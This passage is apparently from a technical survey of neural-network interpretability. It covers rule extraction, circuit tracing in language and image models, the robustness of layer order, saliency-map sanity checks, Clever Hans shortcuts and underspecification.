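NLAs can still reveal things that a model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read the NLA's texts about Qwen's activations than when it read the essays.

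Bazzani and Mossing had less success in finding out why the model made a mistake. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the mark to see whether the mark had changed its answer. None of their improvements made the NLA better at distinguishing mistakes caused by the mark from other mistakes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood similarly concluded that the texts from two of the released NLAs can mention an influence but don't show whether it changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations on one prompt may contain little information about what it would have done on another.

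## How do layers combine into a procedure?

A description of one layer leaves out how later layers use its output. Network A's procedure of checking for "at least one, but not both" requires both of its layers. For larger networks, some researchers write such procedures as logical rules. Others trace which parts influence which and draw the result as a circuit.

### If this pattern, then this class

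On the four permitted inputs, three rules about hidden neurons fully describe Network A:

- If h1 is off, the answer is "same".
- If h1 is on and h2 is off, the answer is "different".
- If h2 is on, the answer is "same".

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) developed an automatic way to find such rules. They wanted rules that hold for every possible input, including untested ones. Of the rules above, only the one about h1 being off does so. The input (0.2, 0.2) turns on h1 alone but gets the answer "same", and (0.6, 0.6) turns on both neurons but gets a score of 0.8 and the answer "different". Adding a condition can repair a rule. If h1 is on, h2 is off and x1 + x2 is above 0.5, the answer is always "different".

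To find candidate rules, Gopinath and colleagues run many inputs through a network and record which neurons in a layer are on. A standard algorithm then learns a decision tree that predicts the class from these states. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final class, so every route through the tree is a candidate rule. The researchers then use a solver called Reluplex to try to prove that a rule holds for all inputs. If the solver finds a counterexample, they add conditions on more neurons and try again.

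They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its inputs include the distance and direction of another aircraft and the speeds of both. Its five outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network they examined has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs, all of them "clear of conflict". But Reluplex could prove the rule only after they added conditions so that it specified the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

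The proved rule is a useful intermediate step in safety proofs. To show that the network outputs "clear of conflict" for a whole range of situations, it is enough to show that the range always produces the pattern and the pattern always produces that output. For one range, this cut the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. For another, a direct proof had not finished after 12 hours, but a proof using the patterns took about three hours, with many jobs running in parallel.

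Some rules are also readable once the researchers translate them back into conditions on the inputs. For one combination of distance and angles, the network advised "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft, and experts on the system confirmed that this was right. But a list of 48 on-off states guarantees an answer without explaining what the network has detected. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that infers the same kind of rule, with early tests on models that handle both images and text.

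### From activations to a decision tree

Gopinath and colleagues use a tree to find rules about one layer at a time. In *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) instead turn the whole network into a tree. They trace each input's activations through the network as a path, adding a section for each hidden layer, and then merge the paths of many inputs into a single tree. For Network A, such a tree would need only three branches, because inputs 01 and 10 produce the same hidden pattern and can share one. Seidel and Borghoff built a prototype to show that the method is feasible for larger networks, including those that process images.

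The number of possible patterns limits both methods. Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. For the 300 hidden neurons of the ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns can never occur, just as Network B's two hidden neurons can never both be on, but the number that can occur still grows quickly.

With two inputs, the linear regions of a first layer with n neurons are the pieces into which n straight lines cut a plane. There are at most this many:

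1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

With two inputs, a layer of 50 neurons can have at most 1,276 patterns. A second layer of 50 neurons can cut each piece of the input space into as many as 1,276 smaller ones, so the limit is about 1.6 million patterns for two layers and 4 × 10¹⁸ for six. Real networks usually have far more than two inputs, which raises the limit further.

Describing a single layer takes fewer rules because each rule ignores how an input reached that layer's pattern. In the ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues also proved 3,600 rules that specified neurons in every layer up to the fifth. Together, these rules covered only 5,532 of the inputs that shared a single fifth-layer pattern.

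### Circuits in image classifiers

Unlike a list of on-off states, a circuit describes what each part contributes. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, gives the best-known early example, a car neuron in InceptionV1 that receives input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. Its connections from the windows detector have positive weights at the top of the area the car neuron covers and negative weights at the bottom. Those from the wheels detector have negative weights at the top and positive weights at the bottom. Those from the car body detector have positive weights, especially towards the bottom.

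"If there are windows above and wheels below, then it is a car" is a fair summary of this circuit, but the neuron adds up evidence rather than checking a list. Strong signals from two detectors can make up for a weak one from the third. (Cammarata's later retraction concerned where the car neuron sends its output, not how it detects cars.)

Reading a circuit like this by hand takes a long time and covers only one neuron. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) automated the process for a whole class of images. Across thousands of images of the class, they counted which neurons were most active in each layer and which earlier neurons influenced them most, then drew the results as an attribution graph. InceptionV1 is good at recognising the tench, a yellow-brown fish, but the graph showed that the class depends partly on a detector for hands holding fish, which uses detectors for people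 and scales. Presumably many of the training photographs showed anglers with their catch.

### Building a replacement for a language model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains one prediction of a language model on one prompt with an "attribution graph", which is built from the features of a transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives.

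Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later one:

f_k = JumpReLU(E_k·x_k)
ŷ_k = D_1→k·f_1 + D_2→k·f_2 + … + D_k→k·f_k

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, f_k is the list of feature activations in that layer, and ŷ_k is the predicted output of its MLP. E and D are weight matrices. JumpReLU is like ReLU but also sets small positive values to 0. Training makes the predictions accurate while a penalty keeps most features at 0. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token.

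The replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP and keeps the attention layers. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's transcoder was less accurate than the research model's, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5%.

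The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error node that supplies the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the MLP's real output. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This would happen even with a poor transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

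### From features to a readable graph

Once these values are fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

The calculation for Network A on the input 11 was a small graph of this kind, in which h1 contributed 2 × 1 = 2 to the score and h2 contributed 1 × (−2) = −2. In a language model, the nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. The weight of an edge between two features combines all the direct routes from one to the other through the residual stream and the attention heads. No edges lead into an error node, so an answer can't be traced back past one.

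Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each influence and rescale the influences entering each node to add up to 1. For each node, they multiply these shares along every path to the output and add up the products, which gives the node's total influence on the answer. They then remove the nodes with the least influence.

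Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from known sources, with removed nodes counted as errors. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a higher pruning threshold kept more of the graph:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, a person groups features that have similar roles on this prompt, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. People usually see diagrams of these groups, so what they see depends on human judgement as well as the algorithm.

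### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or identified the state as Texas and then found its capital.

The graph contains two parallel routes from "Dallas" to "Austin", one direct and one with two steps. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate features that make the name of some capital city more likely. Both the "Texas" features and these capital-city features then activate features that raise the logit of "Austin".

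Because the graph describes the replacement, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They pushed groups of features to negative values, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to 0:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for naming a capital. Haiku named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but barely affected "Texas".
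- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

The researchers also ran a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A fixed association between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so the swap is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked in some cases, but only at greater strength.

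The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence than the changes in its features. This is because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on other features before that layer automatically match the graph.

Other procedures run in parallel. For "36+59=", one path in Haiku estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit from 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the correct first digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Haiku answered 91, so the account of the two paths is incomplete.

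### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The most serious omission is attention. A graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that token because it came just after "Aunt". When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from beside "1945" but not how it had identified 1945 as correct.

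Error nodes can also hide the important steps. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a password-stealing program. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

A graph normally shows only active features, but an inactive feature may explain an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises the subject of a question. To explain a confident but invented answer, researchers need to know why these features stayed off.

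The replacement model may also reach the same result as the original by a different route. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen features activating one another along a seven-step path. The cross-layer version moved all of these features to the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it omits how features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthen each other. If this also happens in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents that model's procedure.

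To check the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they ablated the first, and found a correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model and the original model changed in similar ways, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

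A single feature may not do what its label suggests. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner described two features that both fired on the question "What is the color of grass?" and looked like features for "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second led to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming, and suppressing it did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green. The two features differed in what they led to, so connections help researchers to label features as well as to link them into a procedure.

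Anthropic has released software for making these graphs, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues tried neurons as the units of their graphs and found that transcoder features worked much better. Arora and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the neurons were selected by how strongly they fired rather than by their effect on the answer. They traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B directly through its neurons, which requires no error nodes because the neurons are parts of the model itself.

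Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure m is the difference between the two logits. To test a circuit, they fix every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculate:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons free) ÷ (m for the full model − m with no neurons free)

Suppose the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average, and 4.6 with only the circuit free to vary. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.9. They also do the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest free. This result, which they call completeness, should be close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters. (Ameisen and colleagues use the word "completeness" differently.)

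Arora and colleagues made two changes that kept the neuron circuits small. Earlier studies had measured an MLP's output after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead reduced the circuits about a hundredfold. The second change was in how they estimate each neuron's importance. The usual method averages slopes at several points between two inputs and can be noisy. Their method, RelP, uses a linear approximation of the network around one input and needs only one backward calculation.

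With both changes, about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures, so the neuron circuits were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. However, the sentences follow simple templates, and fixing the other neurons at their averages is an easy test to pass. The six parameter components behind "The princess lost her crown" also gave the right answer on their own, but failed once an adversary could vary the other components.

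Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment. The algorithm found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, naming a capital, and "Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, suppressing a single neuron from the group for naming a capital changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

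The same groups appear in a different model with different units, so they are less likely to be artefacts of the transcoder. But people chose the 23 neurons knowing what to look for, and the explanation doesn't cover the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Do the layers form stages?

Circuits describe the order of steps on particular prompts. The layers of a language model don't seem to have fixed roles, since removing one or changing their order usually doesn't ruin the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted transformer layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Earlier experiments had found the same in residual networks for images, but not in image networks without residual connections.

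The residual stream helps to explain this. Let f and g be the changes that two neighbouring layers add to a stream x:

normal order: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))
swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))
first of the pair deleted: x + g(x)

If neither layer much affects what the other reads, the normal and swapped orders both give approximately x + f(x) + g(x). Deleting a layer removes its contribution but leaves everything else in the stream.

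Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested both changes on GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original accuracy, and swapping two neighbours in the middle did less harm than deleting a layer. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in Pythia. From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

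| Stage | Proposed role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | early attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | work out properties of the text | probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the answer |
| Prediction ensembling | turn these properties into candidate next tokens | more neurons promote particular tokens |
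| Residual sharpening | remove unsuitable candidates | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They stress that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that particular kinds of token may go through them differently. Swapping neighbouring layers also moves each one by only one place, so it provides little evidence about whether an early layer could replace a late one.

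Results also depend on how the layers are changed. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares swapping two layers with replacing one by a copy of the other, which loses one layer's contribution and applies the other's twice. In every model tested, replacement was at least as disruptive as swapping, so two layers can work in either order without doing the same job. The swap test was several times better at identifying layers that could be removed safely in Qwen3-8B, but the two tests did equally well in Llama-3.1-8B.

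More recent experiments find boundaries, though in different places in different models. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipped or repeated every block of consecutive layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18–22 improved the model's score on a set of exam questions without retraining.

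Westerhoff and colleagues also searched six models for a separate sequence of layer skips and repeats for each question. They found sequences that corrected many wrong answers, but undoing a single change usually brought the error back. On multiple-choice questions, the sequences were fitted to the position of the right answer rather than its content. These corrections are therefore weak evidence that a different order of layers improves a model's reasoning.

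The middle layers contribute to the computation even though the network tolerates changes to them. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) skipped layers in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models and measured the effect on later layers, not just on the final output. Later computation depended most on layers away from the two ends, and this region was wider in a larger model.

The order of the steps can be quite strict for a particular question. *MicroLens* (2026) took the residual stream at the word "Russia" in a question about its capital and replaced it with the stream from the same question about Japan. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo". From layer 22 it had no effect, because later tokens already contained the necessary information. The window was even narrower for a question about opposites, where replacing "undue" with "rural" produced "urban"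 only at layers 18 to 20.

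## What does an explanation of the final classification show?

At the coarsest level, a network turns an input into a list of class scores. An explanation at this level connects the classification to things a user can recognise, such as a region of a photograph, and summarises or ignores the layers in between. It addresses the decision the user cares about, and researchers can often produce it without access to the weights. But networks that work differently can give the same answers, as Networks A and B do, so an explanation can fit all of a network's answers and still be wrong about how the network reached them.

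### From contributions to probabilities

Suppose a made-up image classifier has three classes and two neurons in its last hidden layer. One neuron detects legs and the other detects a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. On one photograph of a horse, their activations are 2 and 0.5. Each logit is the sum of the activations multiplied by the weights (there are no biases), so it splits exactly into one contribution per neuron:

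| | "horse" | "cow" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 |
| Tag | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Logit | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| e to the power of the logit | 33.12 | 12.18 | 0.37 |
| Probability | 0.725 | 0.267 | 0.008 |

The exponentials add up to 45.67, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities.

The legs contribute more than the tag to the logit for "horse", but they contribute even more to the logit for "cow". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit for "horse" is 1 higher than the logit for "cow", with the legs contributing −0.5 to that difference and the tag contributing 1.5. The legs are therefore the main reason the network doesn't answer "car", but it chooses "horse" over "cow" only because of the tag.

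An explanation depends on the question. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) distinguish "Why P?", "What if not P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?". In their example, a network recognises a spoonbill (P). The bird's round, pink body helps answer "Why spoonbill?", but flamingos (Q) have similar bodies. The answer to "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" is that this bird lacks an S-shaped neck.

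### The main methods

A saliency map shows which pixels would change a class's score the most if they changed slightly. The simplest version uses the slope of the score S with respect to each pixel:

saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂x_i|

If we treat the two neurons in the example as inputs, the slopes of the "horse" logit are their weights, 1 for legs and 3 for the tag, so the tag has the higher saliency even though the legs contribute more to the logit. The slopes also depend on whether the score is a logit or a probability. Slightly more activation in the legs neuron would raise the "horse" logit but lower the probability of "horse", because the "cow" logit would rise faster. Ross (2018) notes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that slopes can be too small to be informative when an input is far from the boundary between classes.

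A variant called integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the two images at that pixel. These products add up to the difference between the network's scores for the two images.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It starts with the logit and works backwards, giving each neuron i a share of the relevance R of every neuron j that it feeds into:

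R_i = sum over j of (z_ij ÷ total input to j) × R_j

Here z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, typically its activation multiplied by the weight. Apart from the effect of biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the logit. In the example, the legs receive a relevance of 2 and the tag 1.5, the reverse of the saliency ranking. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, they add up to 0.1, so their shares are 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. Practical versions of LRP modify the rule to prevent this.

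Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would alter the class. In the example, the answer becomes "cow" if the tag neuron's activation falls below about 0.17, or if the legs neuron's activation rises above 6. Anyone who can run the network can check a counterfactual. The change to the tag neuron is much smaller, so it is usually the better explanation. But for photographs, the smallest change that works is often a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to a person, so researchers restrict the search to realistic pictures.

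A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. LIME, the best-known method, divides a photograph into patches, hides different combinations of them and records the class probability each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, and each patch's weight shows how much that patch matters. The surrogate holds only near the chosen input. For Network A, a surrogate fitted around (0.3, 0.3) would show both inputs raising the score, while one fitted around (0.9, 0.9) would show both lowering it.

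Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), by Been Kim and colleagues, measures the effect of a concept that a person chooses. Researchers collect pictures that show the concept and others that don't, and train a linear probe to tell them apart at one layer. The probe's weights, v, give the direction that represents the concept. For each picture of the class under study, they calculate a directional derivative, which is the slope of the class's logit as the activations a move in that direction:

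sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the pictures for which this number is positive. In the example, the gradient of the "horse" logit is (1, 3). If the direction for "countryside" is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6, so moving towards "countryside" raises the "horse" logit. The sensitivity is the same for every picture here because nothing non-linear follows the layer, but in earlier layers it varies from picture to picture.

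Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, point out that TCAV assumes a concept corresponds to a straight direction and considers only small changes. The TCAV score also doesn't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class. Even if lab coats raise the score for "doctor", a network may still classify some people in lab coats as something else, or people without them as doctors.

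| Method | Question it answers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly? | gradients |
| LRP | How does the score divide among the pixels? | weights and activations |
| Counterfactual | What change would alter the class? | outputs (gradients speed up the search) |
| Local surrogate | Which parts matter for inputs close to this one? | outputs |
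| TCAV | Would more of this concept raise the score? | activations and gradients at one layer |

### Do saliency maps depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map can look convincing without explaining the network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network, and found that some looked strikingly similar to it.

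They then replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recalculated the maps. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which adds up the activation maps of a late layer's detectors, weighted by their average gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes backwards through each ReLU, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the class no longer matched those in the original map.

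In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

Later papers agree that a map should depend on the network, but question what the test shows about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures can distort the test's result. When a picture has a single object in the centre, a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but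 only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test on this task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. Noisy maps score well, because two maps of random noise have almost nothing in common. The test also randomises the lower layers last. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions each method ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods that pass the randomisation test.

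A failure can still reveal a real fault in the method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. After the last three layers of a classifier were randomized, SplitLRP's maps ranked the pixels almost exactly as before (a correlation of about 1.00). The paper attributes this to the way the method works backwards through matrices with no negative entries, which produces rapidly growing numbers that outweigh the effect of those layers.

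### Recent tests of accuracy

A map's faithfulness is how well it reflects the network's actual use of the input. To measure it, researchers can remove the parts that the map ranks highest, for example by blurring them, and see how far the score falls. In the three-class example, setting the tag neuron to 0 reduces the probability of "horse" from 0.73 to 0.37, while setting the legs neuron to 0 reduces it only to 0.69. But removing the legs neuron lowers the logit by 2, while removing the tag neuron lowers it by 1.5. The same test supports the saliency ranking if it uses probabilities and the LRP ranking if it uses logits.

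*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, lists other choices that affect the result, including the size of the removed regions and what replaces them. A grey square also makes a photograph unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason. In an earlier benchmark, Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the network after each removal, and several methods then did little better than a random ranking.

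Other tests compare maps with the position of the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 pictures. A common measure checks whether a map's highest point lies in a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored 100% on three of the networks, but the boxes were so large that a random point would land inside about 60% of the time. For six of the methods, the paper also measured how much of the whole map fell within the object's exact outline. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored between 51% and 60% on the same three networks, and none of the six methods scored above 60% on any network. A random map would score 18%.

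The best method for one network was often a poor choice for another. Across pairs of networks, the average correlation between the rankings of methods was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. A good result on an older kind of classifier is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a newer one.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 classifiers with between 7 million and 303 million parameters in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. In most comparisons, the maps for larger networks did not match the annotated regions any better. Some networks classified well even though their maps barely overlapped these regions.

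Such a mismatch may mean that the map is wrong or that the network is using the background. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that people can mark where an object is, but not which evidence a network will use. A map that correctly shows that a network relies on the background will score badly for location.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Saliency maps have nevertheless exposed real faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Its LRP maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classification, and adding it to a picture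 of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers of the competition that used these photographs had overlooked the tags for years.

Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. The other classifier, a deep neural network, used the horse and rider and ignored the tag. But for some aeroplane pictures, it relied on the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. This padding was usually plain blue because aeroplanes tend to appear against the sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this fault when they looked through the maps by hand. They found it by clustering the maps for each class to reveal the different strategies behind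 the same answer.

The same fault can spread from a foundation model, a large model trained on general data, to the many models that other developers build on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used a foundation model called PubMedCLIP to build a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but in the more varied of the two data sources it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the cases without the disease. A version of LRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays as similar because they had similar text printed on them. CLIP, a general-purpose model, likewise relied on a logo in the corner to match pictures of garbage trucks. When the researchers added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

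Models that answer questions about images can sometimes do so without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, and often described images they had not been given. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on one chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat all the leading models tested, and its average score was more than 10% above that of radiologists. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray, although a model that can guess without the image may still use it when it is available.

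In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept each yes-or-no question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray. The answer should stay the same if the new X-ray has the same finding and change if it has the opposite one.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers that changed, same finding (%) | Correct answers that changed, opposite finding (%) |
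|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

The first three models use the X-ray, but they fail to change about half of their correct answers when they should. LLaVA-Med-7B answers "yes" whatever the picture shows. Mistral's answers change about as often when the finding stays the same as when it is reversed, so the changes have little to do with the finding. A model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, better than both LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral. This test reveals a serious fault without access to the models' weights or activations, but it doesn't show its cause.

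Benchmarks can also remove some of the shortcuts. For *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 medical questions designed to require the image, and accuracy with the text alone fell to 5.2%.

### Underspecification

A standard test set often can't distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. If every horse picture in the training and test data had a tag, a classifier that recognised horses and one that recognised tags could both score 100%. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can produce many models that are indistinguishable on the usual test data but behave differently in use.

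In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models trained identically except for the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights, could have the same test accuracy but differ significantly in behaviour. They concluded that researchers should judge models by stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions, as well as by accuracy on data like the training data. An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another with the same training data, code and accuracy.

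Further ordinary testing may not identify the best model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained sets of 50 medical image classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In one set, measured accuracy varied by up to 16%, but there was too little test data to show that any of this difference was real. Models that did well on the validation data, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse on the test data.

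A well-chosen input can distinguish between models that ordinary tests cannot tell apart, as (0.5, 0.5) does for Networks A and B. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two such models.

Explanations can also help find the candidates. Ross trains a classifier, uses its gradients to find the parts of the input it relies on, and then trains another with a penalty for relying on the same parts. Repeating this produces a series of classifiers with similar accuracy but different strategies. An expert can then choose between them, using knowledge that the data don't contain. In one set of hospital records, for example, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern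 would do well on test data from the same hospitals, but a doctor would recognise that using the model to decide who needs care could be fatal.

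## What does one trained network look like at every level?

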